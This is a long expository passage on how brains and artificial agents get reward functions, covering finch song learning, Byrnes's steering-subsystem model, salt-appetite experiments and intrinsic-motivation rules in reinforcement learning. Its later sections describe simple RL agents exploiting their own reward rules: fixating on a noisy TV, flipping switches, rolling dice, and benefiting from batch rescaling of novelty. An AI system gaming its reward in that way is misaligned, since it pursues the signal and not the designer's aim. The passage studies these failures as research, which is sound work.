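1. While the tutor sings, the circuit receives his sounds together with the timing signal.
2. Its connections change until they cancel the sound that usually comes at each moment. The tutor's song now produces very little activity.
3. When the young bird practises, the timing signal sets off the same cancellation, but the sound is now his own. Whatever doesn't match the tutor's song remains and excites the neurons.
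4. The average activity of these neurons is the error, and reward is the negative of this error.

The table shows a simplified example for one moment in the song, with sound in just two bands of pitch.

| Song | Low band | High band | Left after cancellation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor, before learning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tutor, after learning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
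| Young bird, early attempt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Young bird, later attempt | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 |

To check that such an error could teach a song, Gong and colleagues used it to train a simple artificial agent. The agent produces each syllable by mixing stored pieces of a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. It tries a mixture a, chosen at random around its usual mixture μ, and updates its estimates as follows:

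δ = −10 × error − V

μ ← μ + αδ(a − μ)

V ← V + αδ

Suppose the error is 0.3, as in the early attempt, and the agent expected a reward of V = −5. The reward is −3, so δ is 2. If α is 0.1, the usual mixture moves 20% of the way towards the one the agent just tried, and V rises to −4.8. When an attempt is worse than expected, the usual mixture moves away from the one the agent tried. The agent learned to reproduce the tutor's spectrogram within 2,500 trials, using only the reward that the circuit computed.

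### Four versions of the circuit

Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit, which differ in their neurons and in which connections learn. One has only excitatory neurons, and the other three also have inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of others. In the first three versions, a connection weakens when the neurons at both ends are active together. In the fourth, connections to and from the inhibitory neurons strengthen when this happens, so a familiar sound produces more inhibition, which again reduces activity.

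To choose between them, the researchers compared the simulations with recordings from an auditory area in adult zebra finches. The birds sang normally, sang while white noise played over some syllables, or sang after being deafened. A small share of the birds' neurons became much more active after the noise, and a larger share did after deafening.

| Neurons in the circuit | Connections that learn | Matches data from deafened birds | Copes with few connections from HVC | Teaches the agent every syllable |
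|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory only | HVC to excitatory | No | No | Yes |
| Both kinds | HVC to excitatory | Only if HVC connections are dense | No | Yes |
| Both kinds | Excitatory to excitatory | No | Yes | No |
| Both kinds | Between excitatory and inhibitory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth version fits best. The second column from the right separates the versions more cleanly than the column before it, and it matters because anatomists find only sparse connections from HVC to these auditory areas. The first two versions have to store the whole tutor song in those few connections, while the other two can spread it over the many connections within the circuit.

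In the fourth version, learning has two phases. In the first, the circuit rapidly becomes more sensitive, so a given mismatch produces a larger response. In the second, slower phase, the sound that produces the smallest response shifts towards the tutor's song. When Gong and colleagues removed the second phase's changes, that sound shifted back towards silence. An agent trained by such a circuit would get its highest reward for sounds that are too quiet, and in the simulations it learned less well as a result.

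The model shows that simple changes in connections are enough to turn a remembered sound into a reward, but it doesn't show that a finch's brain works this way. The recordings that favour the fourth version come from adults, while the theory is about young birds memorising a song. The model also treats several auditory areas as one circuit. The agent's task is easier than a bird's because the agent mixes ready-made pieces of sound, whereas a bird has to find out which muscle movements produce them.

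### What the bird inherits

Gong and colleagues built into their model the rule that less leftover activity means more reward. A real bird presumably inherits an equivalent rule, along with the readiness to memorise a song early in life and the pathways that carry the result to dopamine neurons. These pathways are specialised for song, so song learning shows how an animal can fill in one part of an inherited reward function but gives little reason to think that a finch could adopt a completely different kind of goal.

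Young birds also prefer some songs to others. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) let young males press keys to hear either their father's song or a familiar neighbour's. On average, the birds preferred their father's song before they began to sing, and the strength of this preference predicted how well they later copied it. Hearing the father's song may therefore be rewarding in itself, perhaps for social reasons. If so, an external reward could help determine which song a bird memorises, even though he later practises without one.

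Inheritance also limits what a bird will copy. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) studied zebra finches raised by Bengalese finch foster parents. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song, so the rhythm appears to be innate. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory cortex that register these gaps and, during the learning period, fire selectively to zebra finch song.

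## How can a brain come to value things its genes could not specify?

A zebra finch learns his song but apparently inherits the machinery that rewards him for matching it. Genes can't prepare a child for money in the same way, because coins, banknotes and bank balances have no look or sound in common. She has to learn what money is before she can want it. Friendship is far older than money, but genes still could not specify who a particular child's friends will be.

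Part of the problem is that genes can't wire a learned concept, such as money, directly to a reward circuit. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Genes can build this circuit because the detector and the escape response both sit in predictable places. The concept of money, however, is a pattern of activity that forms in the cortex during a person's life, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will take part.

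### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has proposed a solution to this problem. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) sets out a recent version, which divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account, its output is useless early in life and improves only through experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of innate circuits. It has its own simple senses for things like taste and pain, and it produces the reward signal.

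A set of trained predictors links the two:

1. The cortex forms a "thought". Byrnes uses the word broadly, for whatever an animal is perceiving, doing and expecting at that moment.
2. Predictors in the striatum and nearby regions receive this pattern. Each one learns to anticipate a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to salivate. The largest predictor anticipates *valence*, Byrnes's term for how good or bad the steering subsystem rates the thought as a whole.
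3. The predictions travel to the steering subsystem, where innate circuits combine them with the state of the body and rate the thought.
4. A thought with a high rating persists and can control behaviour. A thought with a low rating gives way to another.
5. The signals that the steering subsystem actually sends then train the predictors.

The genes only have to specify the predictors and what the steering subsystem does with their output, not which concepts will activate the predictors.

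### A menu that makes the mouth water

Suppose a woman has never eaten lasagne. Let x be how active her concept "lasagne is coming" is, and let w be the strength of its connection to the salivation predictor. The prediction is p = wx. When food reaches her mouth, an innate circuit sends the signal s = 1, and the connection changes by α(s − p)x. With α = 0.5, three meals and a menu give:

| Event | Concept (x) | Prediction (p) | Innate signal (s) | Connection afterwards (w) |
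|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lasagne | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second lasagne | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Third lasagne | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Reading "lasagne" on a menu | 0.8 | 0.7 | None yet | 0.875 |

Her mouth waters when she reads the word on the menu, although humans did not evolve to respond to menus. The steering subsystem can now apply an innate rule such as "expected food is good in proportion to hunger". If her hunger is 1, the thought of ordering is rated 0.7. After a large meal, when her hunger is 0.1, the rating falls to 0.07.

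The connection doesn't weaken while she waits for her order. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem usually treats a prediction as correct until it has clear evidence of its own, such as food in the mouth or a very long wait with no food, so there is no error to learn from before then.

Money could become appealing in a similar way, through the valence predictor, if having money has led to good things often enough. Friendship is harder to explain because it has no obvious equivalent of food in the mouth. The hypothalamic circuit for social contact that Liu and colleagues traced might supply one of the innate signals, and other circuits might respond to faces, voices or touch. Byrnes treats social instincts as a difficult case.

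It is standard neuroscience that the hypothalamus regulates bodily needs, that animals salivate at learned cues, and that the striatum learns to predict reward. Byrnes describes the rest of this picture as his own view, not a consensus. The most speculative parts are the hundreds of separate predictors and the claim that nearly everything outside the hypothalamus and brainstem starts from scratch. The neurons in the finch's auditory cortex that respond to an apparently innate rhythm don't fit that last claim well. Their selectivity might come from lower areas that send them signals, but it doesn't seem to come from experience alone.

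### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The best-known evidence for an innate rule acting on a learned expectation comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. One lever signaled a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another signaled sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquid arrived through a tube, so the rats got it whatever they did.

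After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. No rat had tasted the strong salt solution in this state.

| Lever | Behaviour during training | Behaviour at the first test with salt appetite |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Turned away and retreated | Approached, sniffed and nibbled |
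| Sugar | Approached and nibbled | No significant change |
| Nothing | Almost no approach | No significant change |

The rats now approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. More than 80% of them also made the mouth and paw movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. When the researchers gave them the salt solution again later that day, this time the rats reacted as if they liked it, but tasting it didn't make the lever any more attractive. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the lever lost most of its appeal.

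A stored value can't explain this, because the rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so they had no prediction error to learn from. Even after a first taste, the lever's value would rise only from −1 to 0 if the salt were now worth 1 and the learning rate were 0.5. Planning from remembered rewards can't explain it either, because every strong salt taste the rats could remember was disgusting. The monkeys in the devaluation tests, by contrast, had just eaten the food whose value had changed.

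Other experiments support this. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats with a new salt appetite drank bitter or sour liquids that had earlier contained salt, even when the salt was gone and they had never tasted salt while deprived of it.

The model in that paper describes the change with a factor κ for the current state of the brain:

value of the cue now = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

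Here r is the learned reward for the cue, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of what follows. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is zero. If r is −1 and nothing of value follows, the lever's value in training is −1. When the salt appetite raises κ to 20, log κ becomes about 3 and the lever's value rises to about 2.

This equation allows an instant reversal, but it doesn't explain why the lever that predicted nothing stayed unattractive. If κ rose for every cue, that lever should have become more attractive too. The appetite has to act specifically on cues for salt, so the rat's brain must have stored what the salt lever predicts as well as how bad the salt was. Robinson and Berridge reach the same conclusion, proposing that the salt lever evokes a sensory memory of saltiness, which the brain then evaluates according to its present state. The drive-reduction model could supply that evaluation,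 as long as the animal can estimate from the lever what is about to enter its body.

The researchers also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, in 21 other rats. In rats with a salt appetite, seeing the salt lever increased Fos in the ventral tegmental area and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Their summary also lists the orbitofrontal cortex, but the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Activity in the nucleus accumbens also does not prove that dopamine produces the new desire. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently when an animal is short of sodium, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That experiment concerned salt itself, and a learned cue might work differently.

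### How could an innate circuit detect a thought about salt?

An inherited rule such as "salt is good when sodium is low" is useless before the first taste unless the steering subsystem receives a signal that salt is coming. Byrnes considered three possible sources for this signal in an earlier essay, which he has since marked as outdated.

One possibility was the cortex's own predictions. If the cortex is always predicting its next inputs, some connection might carry its prediction about taste back to the steering subsystem. Byrnes found no independent evidence that the cortex sends out this kind of information.

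Another idea was that the steering subsystem could reward the cortex for sending a special signal to report salt on the tongue. The cortex might then send the same signal when it imagined salt. But a rat could also learn to send the signal whenever it was short of sodium, whatever it was thinking about, because this would bring reward too.

Byrnes preferred a separate predictor that learns which patterns in the cortex come just before the taste of salt, like the salivation predictor in the menu example. Since the taste itself trains this predictor, a false alarm leads to a correction, whereas the reporting scheme might have rewarded it. He still holds this view, but he first placed the predictor in the amygdala, then suggested the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, and now suggests a wider group of regions around the striatum.

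The essay originally said that the innate circuit rewards the thought of salt. Readers objected, because under that rule a salt-deprived rat could collect reward indefinitely by imagining salt. Byrnes then proposed that the circuit rewards *increases* in the expectation of salt and penalises decreases. If the rat's expectation rises from 0 to 0.3 when it thinks of the lever, and then to 0.9 when it sets off towards the lever, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. If the rat then gives up, it loses 0.9, so an abandoned plan earns nothing overall.

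Byrnes also offers a simpler explanation, which he thinks is less likely. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium at times before the experiment, and their ordinary food must have contained some salt. They could have learned that mildly salty food is good when they are low on sodium, then generalised to the strong solution. A stricter test would keep the rats' sodium steady from birth.

### Expectations that don't reach the innate circuit

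Rats often fail to make this kind of connection. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water would be especially good now. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

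Robinson and Berridge attribute the contrast to the type of learning. Their lever was a signal that became attractive in itself, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action based on its remembered results. Byrnes thinks timing may matter more. In the Dead Sea experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt came as soon as it withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk to a food or drink tray and push open a flap. Byrnes suggests that predictions of specific bodily events, such as a salty taste, fade quickly with delay and distraction, whereas predictions of overall valence can extend much further into the future.

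An accidental finding supports him. Balleine noticed in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but immediately became much less likely to open the flap to the food tray, the last step before eating. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that rats needed less new experience to adjust actions that had nearly immediate results.

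An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) is an apparent counterexample, because salt-deprived rats immediately pressed a lever more even though they had to walk to the drink. During training, the lever had given some rats salt water and others plain water, and the other drink had become available without any action. Both groups pressed equally often in the test, so their new motivation evidently wasn't tied to what the lever had produced. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself had become a cue for salt, which made the rats generally more active, and that the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

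If he is right, innate circuits can revalue things that an animal expects within seconds but have little direct influence on distant plans. A student working towards a law degree would depend almost entirely on learned valence. Byrnes added in 2026 that this contrast is probably too sharp for humans, since just thinking of a food that once made someone sick can make them nauseous.

### Goals from a single instruction

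People can also begin to learn from an outcome as soon as someone tells them it is the goal. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) found that unfamiliar images could take the place of rewards when people learned by trial and error. The images also produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, and activity in prefrontal regions involved in deliberate control may have helped shape these signals. An earlier version of the study, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, describes the images as abstract patterns that participants saw only once, so their value can't have come from earlier pairings with money or food. But brain imaging can't measure dopamine directly, so the signals show only that these circuits responded to the images much as they do to rewards.

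Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, used a similar task to study how this works. Each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal". A picture then appeared, and the participant pressed one of three keys. Participants had to learn the correct key for each of six pictures. Pressing the correct key always produced the goal image. In effect, participants computed a reward of 1 when the outcome matched the goal in memory and 0 when it didn't.

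The 54 participants in one experiment learned better from ordinary points than from goal images, even when they had only one goal image to remember. The difference in accuracy was probably between 3 and 10 percentage points. Learning got worse as the number of pairs of images in a block rose from one to four, although each trial involved only one pair and people still recognised the goals about as well as they recognised points. Molinaro and Collins think that holding a goal in working memory uses resources that would otherwise help with learning.

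A second experiment, with 51 people, used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. Four of them were goals. In some blocks a simple rule separated the goals from the rest, such as "all the full ones". In others, participants had to consider all three features. Learning accuracy was about 3 to 13 percentage points higher when there was a simple rule. The researchers conclude that people compress a set of goals into a rule, which can move into long-term memory and eventually work automatically. They haven't yet established how the brain does this.

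These experiments show that a sentence can supply the standard in a reward function. They don't show that people come to care about the images in any lasting way, and participants probably wouldn't seek them out a week later. The real reward may also have been doing what the experimenter asked, since following instructions has brought people approval since childhood.

More lasting additions to the reward function might come from conditioned reinforcement, the process that creates secondary rewards, or from imitation. Conditioned reinforcement could simplify decisions. If money is itself rewarding, a person comparing two jobs can compare the salaries without imagining everything she might buy. In imitation, a person comes to want something because she sees others pursue it. This could let a child learn what is worth having without trying everything, and people who want the same things may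 find it easier to cooperate.

But as with savings, learned value may be enough to explain the appeal of money. To show that the reward function itself had changed, researchers would need evidence that money still reinforces *new* behaviour after a person has learned that it no longer buys anything.

### Innate signals or acquired goals?

Nativists such as Byrnes hold that reward consists of innate signals and that everything else has only learned value. Others, such as Juechems and Summerfield, hold that reward is progress towards goals, many of which people acquire during their lives.

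The strongest objection to the nativist view is that it is too reductive. Suppose a woman keeps a promise to a friend who has died. She can't expect any more of his company, and it seems wrong to say that she is really seeking an innate signal. A nativist can answer that innate signals explain how she came to care about her friend, but that she now wants to keep the promise. Byrnes makes a similar argument about a hunger striker who wants both food and freedom. He thinks both desires depend on both subsystems, rather than hunger coming from instinct and the wish for freedom from reason.

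This answer is right about what she wants, but it makes the theory hard to test. If her feelings for her friend faded, a nativist could say that the innate signals had stopped. If her feelings lasted, the nativist could say that the steering subsystem had kept using the old prediction because nothing had contradicted it. The theory needs to specify in advance which innate signals support friendship and how long a learned value lasts without them.

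The goal-based view avoids this reduction but still has to explain where goals such as becoming a lawyer come from. Explaining one goal by another leads to a regress. McDougle and colleagues' results don't show where goals come from, because the experimenters chose them.

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) suggests a way to combine the views. It proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but that once they commit to one, they mainly value progress towards it. Innate signals and learned values could then guide the choice of goal, which would end the regress, and the goal would supply the reward afterwards.

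Brain imaging gives this combination some support. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. In most earlier studies people always chose the best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted the goal. When the researchers separated the two, choices and brain activity depended mostly on how well the options fitted the goal. But they also found distinct signals for how rewarding the options were, so adopting a goal evidently doesn't erase other kinds of value.

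### Goals and the states an agent distinguishes

So far we have described goals as assigning rewards to situations the agent can already tell apart. Amir, Niv and Langdon propose that goals also shape which situations an agent treats as different. At a train station, for example, a traveller who wants to get home may divide the trains into those that stop in her town and those that don't, while a railway enthusiast may divide them by type of locomotive.

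Molinaro and Collins's eight figures combine two shapes, two colours and two fills. If the goal is any full figure, a learner needs only two categories, full and empty, instead of eight. If the goal changes to any purple figure, she again needs two, but divided by colour. Grouping situations this way speeds up learning because experience with one full figure applies to all of them. But someone who has ignored colour will have learned little that helps when colour starts to matter.

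Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, found brain activity that fits the proposal. When people's goals changed, parts of the prefrontal cortex, but not sensory areas, represented the same items differently according to how useful each was for the current goal. The prefrontal cortex also encoded value in a way that stayed the same across goals, which could let people reuse some of what they had learned under an earlier goal.

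## What rules can an artificial agent use to reward itself?

An experimenter can give a person a new goal in one sentence, because the person understands language and usually wants to cooperate. An untrained artificial agent does neither. A designer who doesn't want to write a separate reward for every task has two main alternatives. One is to write a general rule, such as "reward whatever is hard to predict", and use it in many environments. The other is to let a computer search through possible reward functions and keep the best.

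Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, adopt a criterion for the general rules: they compare pieces of information with each other and ignore what the information means. By this criterion hunger is not an intrinsic motivation, even though it arises inside the body. Designers usually add the intrinsic reward to a task reward, multiplied by a weight λ:

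r = r_task + λ × r_intrinsic

### Five general rules

One common rule rewards prediction error. This error concerns what the agent will observe next, whereas the dopamine error δ concerns reward. A network φ turns each observation x into a short list of numbers, called features, and a second network f predicts the next list from the present observation and the action a. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

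r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

If the agent predicts (0.2, 0.5) and gets (0.6, 0.2), the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. As f improves with practice, the reward shrinks, and the agent has reason to try something else.

Novelty rewards depend on how often the agent has been in a situation. A simple version is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so other versions measure how far an observation is from those in memory. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the output of another whose random weights never change. The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations, and its error serves as the reward.

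A learning-progress rule, such as Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, pays only for a fall in prediction error.

*Empowerment* is the influence that an agent's actions have on what it will observe:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the next observation S′ provides about the action A, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in situation s. In the middle of a grid, four moves lead to four different squares, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent in place, so there are only three outcomes, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In larger environments, a designer can estimate this by training a network to predict the action from the observations before and after it.

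Looking only one step ahead can miss much of the effect that actions have together. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example similar to a lamp that lights only if two successive button presses differ. If the agent presses at random and forgets its first press, it can't predict the lamp from either press alone, but the two presses together control the lamp completely, which amounts to one bit of information.

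The last rule turns curiosity around and rewards the agent for avoiding surprise:

r = log₂ p(s′)

The agent's reward for being in situation s′ is log₂ p, where p is the probability its own model gives to that situation. A situation it expects half the time has a reward of −1, and one it expects 1% of the time has a reward of about −6.6. In a changeable environment, this rule can encourage useful work, such as keeping a room at a steady temperature. If p is fixed in advance around healthy bodily states, the rule resembles a homeostatic reward. But if the agent learns p from experience, it may get the most reward by staying in a dark, silent room, where its sensory input is easy to predict.

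The table compares how much each rule pays in four places.

| Rule | Familiar corridor | Unexplored room | Screen of random static | Panel of switches the agent has mastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Nothing | A lot | A lot, permanently | Nothing |
| Novelty | Little | A lot | A lot, if each picture counts as new | Little |
| Learning progress | Nothing | A lot, while it learns | Nothing on average | Nothing |
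| Empowerment | Little | Depends on the layout | Nothing, if it can't affect the picture | A lot |
| Minimising surprise | A lot | Little | Little | A lot, if it leaves the switches alone |

### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested how much agents could learn with prediction error as their only reward. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to evaluate them afterwards.

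The agents also got no signal that a game had ended. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if it gets a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive, so an end signal would have given away part of the task. Without that signal, dying just returned the agent to the start of the game. Agents learned to avoid dying because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so it gave them little reward.

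The researchers compared four kinds of features. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, worked fairly well but were somewhat unstable. *Inverse-dynamics features* come from a network trained to work out which action the agent took between two observations, so they mostly capture things the agent can affect. Agents with these features beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents with features from an untrained random network did so in 70%, perhaps because features that never change give the predictor a steady target.

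In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that the game software broke down. In a nine-room maze with a single reward at the goal, agents without curiosity never reached it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time.

Beating random play is a low standard, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in many games because designers arrange them so that progress leads to new sights. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates more complicated patterns, and running out of lives brings back the original wall. The agents benefited from this design even without access to the score. Curiosity may work less reliably in environments that weren't designed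 for players.

### The noisy television

Suppose one pixel on a television is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect 0.25 from this pixel forever without learning anything.

Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Even a predictable process has the same effect if the agent's model is too simple to capture it or if the agent can't observe its cause.

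Inverse-dynamics features partly solve the problem because they can leave out static that the agent doesn't affect. They help less when the agent can change the static with a remote control. Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. If three predictors predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the random pixel, the agent gets a reward, but once all of them have learned to predict 0.5, the reward is zero. A third method has the network estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that estimate from the prediction error.

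*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returns to rewarding learning progress. The reward is the logarithm of the error expected before the model's latest update, minus the logarithm of the current error. A fall in error from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore earns the same reward, about 0.69, as a fall from 0.08 to 0.04. For the random pixel, the two terms cancel on average.

The table compares seven methods in a simulation of a car in a valley. It gives the share of possible combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers.

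| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Distance from remembered observations (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Another distance-based novelty reward (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 64% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
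| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Noise reduced exploration least for the learning progress method, but four other methods explored more without noise. In the noisy version, learning progress led the disagreement method by only six points, and its own result had a spread of 15 points either way. In Atari games where standing still replaced the screen with a random photograph, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise but lost all of it with noise.

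Hou and colleagues also claim that their reward rises and falls with *information gain*, the amount the agent learns about how its environment works. Their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that, under their assumptions, it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. An experience that teaches the agent less could therefore produce a larger reward than one that teaches it more.

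### Toys, dice and other traps

An agent can also get stuck on things that aren't noisy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in September 2026, collects several examples:

- An agent that seeks empowerment might keep flipping a switch with many settings, because each flip has a clear and predictable effect.
- A robot with a notebook might fill it with random symbols. The page later reveals everything the robot did, so its actions have a large influence on what it will observe.
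- Two agents might exchange meaningless messages. If one sends random messages and the other always replies in a predictable way, the first controls what it hears next.
- An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world might roll a die forever. Each roll of a fair die resolves log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty, even after the agent has learned all there is to know about the die.

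Novelty rewards can fail when a designer rescales them within each batch of experience. If two episodes score 10 and 20 for novelty, rescaling might turn these into 0 and 1. If the agent later explores much less and scores 0.1 and 0.2, these also become 0 and 1, so the agent gets the same rewards for less exploration.

Some rules can make up for each other's weaknesses. One method teaches an agent a set of skills by rewarding it when an observer can tell from its position which skill it is using. The agent can satisfy this rule by moving a tiny distance in a different direction for each skill. Adding a reward for distance from positions it has already visited encourages it to go further. Combining prediction error with information gain can help an agent distinguish an unexplored part of a map from static, since both are hard to predict but the agent learns much about the world only from the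 map.

The paper argues that the toy problem probably has no solution within the agent. Even people addicted to video games eventually have to stop because they run out of resources. The paper therefore proposes an environment in which actions use up energy and a tired agent's movements become weak and unreliable. Low energy would reduce empowerment, so the agent would have a reason to find food even without a direct reward for eating. The paper proposes experiments to test this but reports no results.

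Even if the idea works, the designer would have moved part of the task from the reward into the laws of the simulated world. Someone also has to decide whether the agent should seek novelty, control or predictability, which features to use, and how much weight to give the rule when the agent has a task to do.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward function into a search problem. A designer specifies a learner, a set R of possible reward functions, a range of environments and an outer objective F. The best reward function is

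r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the whole history of a learner that used r in an environment drawn at random from the range. The learner tries to maximise r throughout its life and never sees F. Only the outer search uses F, once the life is over.

In one experiment, agents lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. F counted the steps on which an agent was not hungry, and water earned nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

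| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst did not directly affect F. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents with other reward functions spent far more time free of thirst but ate less.

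In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and colleagues found a similar result for play. Each agent had a lifetime of 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes, which contained food only during the second half. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for being near a half-open box than near an open or closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half opening boxes, so they had already learned where to go when the food appeared.

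### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

Rewarding an agent for eating can work badly even when the outer objective is to eat, as a third experiment by Singh and colleagues shows. A simulated bird lives in three short corridors. A worm sits at the end of one of them, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

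The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that it learns from experience. The model treats what the bird can see now as the whole situation, so it can't represent that the bird has just checked a corridor and found it empty. It keeps predicting food in places where the bird has eaten before, and a bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck.

The researchers added a second reward, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps gives a reward of 0.5, and repeating it after 20 steps gives 0.95. They then searched for the best weighting of the two rewards. The results are averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps.

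| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward function gives the bird almost seven times as much reward for an action it has not taken for a long time as for a meal. This keeps the bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor and makes up for its poor model. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked, and had enough time to learn, would not need this help.

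The set R always includes the direct reward, so the best reward in R can't do worse on average than the direct one in the environments used for the search. It might do worse in other environments. For example, if thirst didn't prevent eating, the thirst penalty would make agents go to the water unnecessarily.

### Evolved and trained reward functions

Testing every candidate is only practical for very simple reward functions. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already used evolution instead in 1991, in a simulated world with food and predators. Each of their agents inherited two neural networks. The *evaluation network* judged how good the present situation was and stayed the same throughout the agent's life. The *action network* chose movements and learned from changes in that judgement:

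r = evaluation of the new situation − evaluation of the old one

If an agent rates its situation at 0.2 and then at 0.6 after moving next to a plant, it gets a reward of 0.4. Reward in homeostatic models has the same form, as a fall in drive, but here evolution had to discover what counts as an improvement. The agents were given no explicit score, but those with better evaluation networks tended to survive and leave more offspring. Populations that combined evolution with learning generally lasted longer than populations with only one. Singh and colleagues classify the evaluation networks as secondary reward functions, whereas they themselves search for primary ones.

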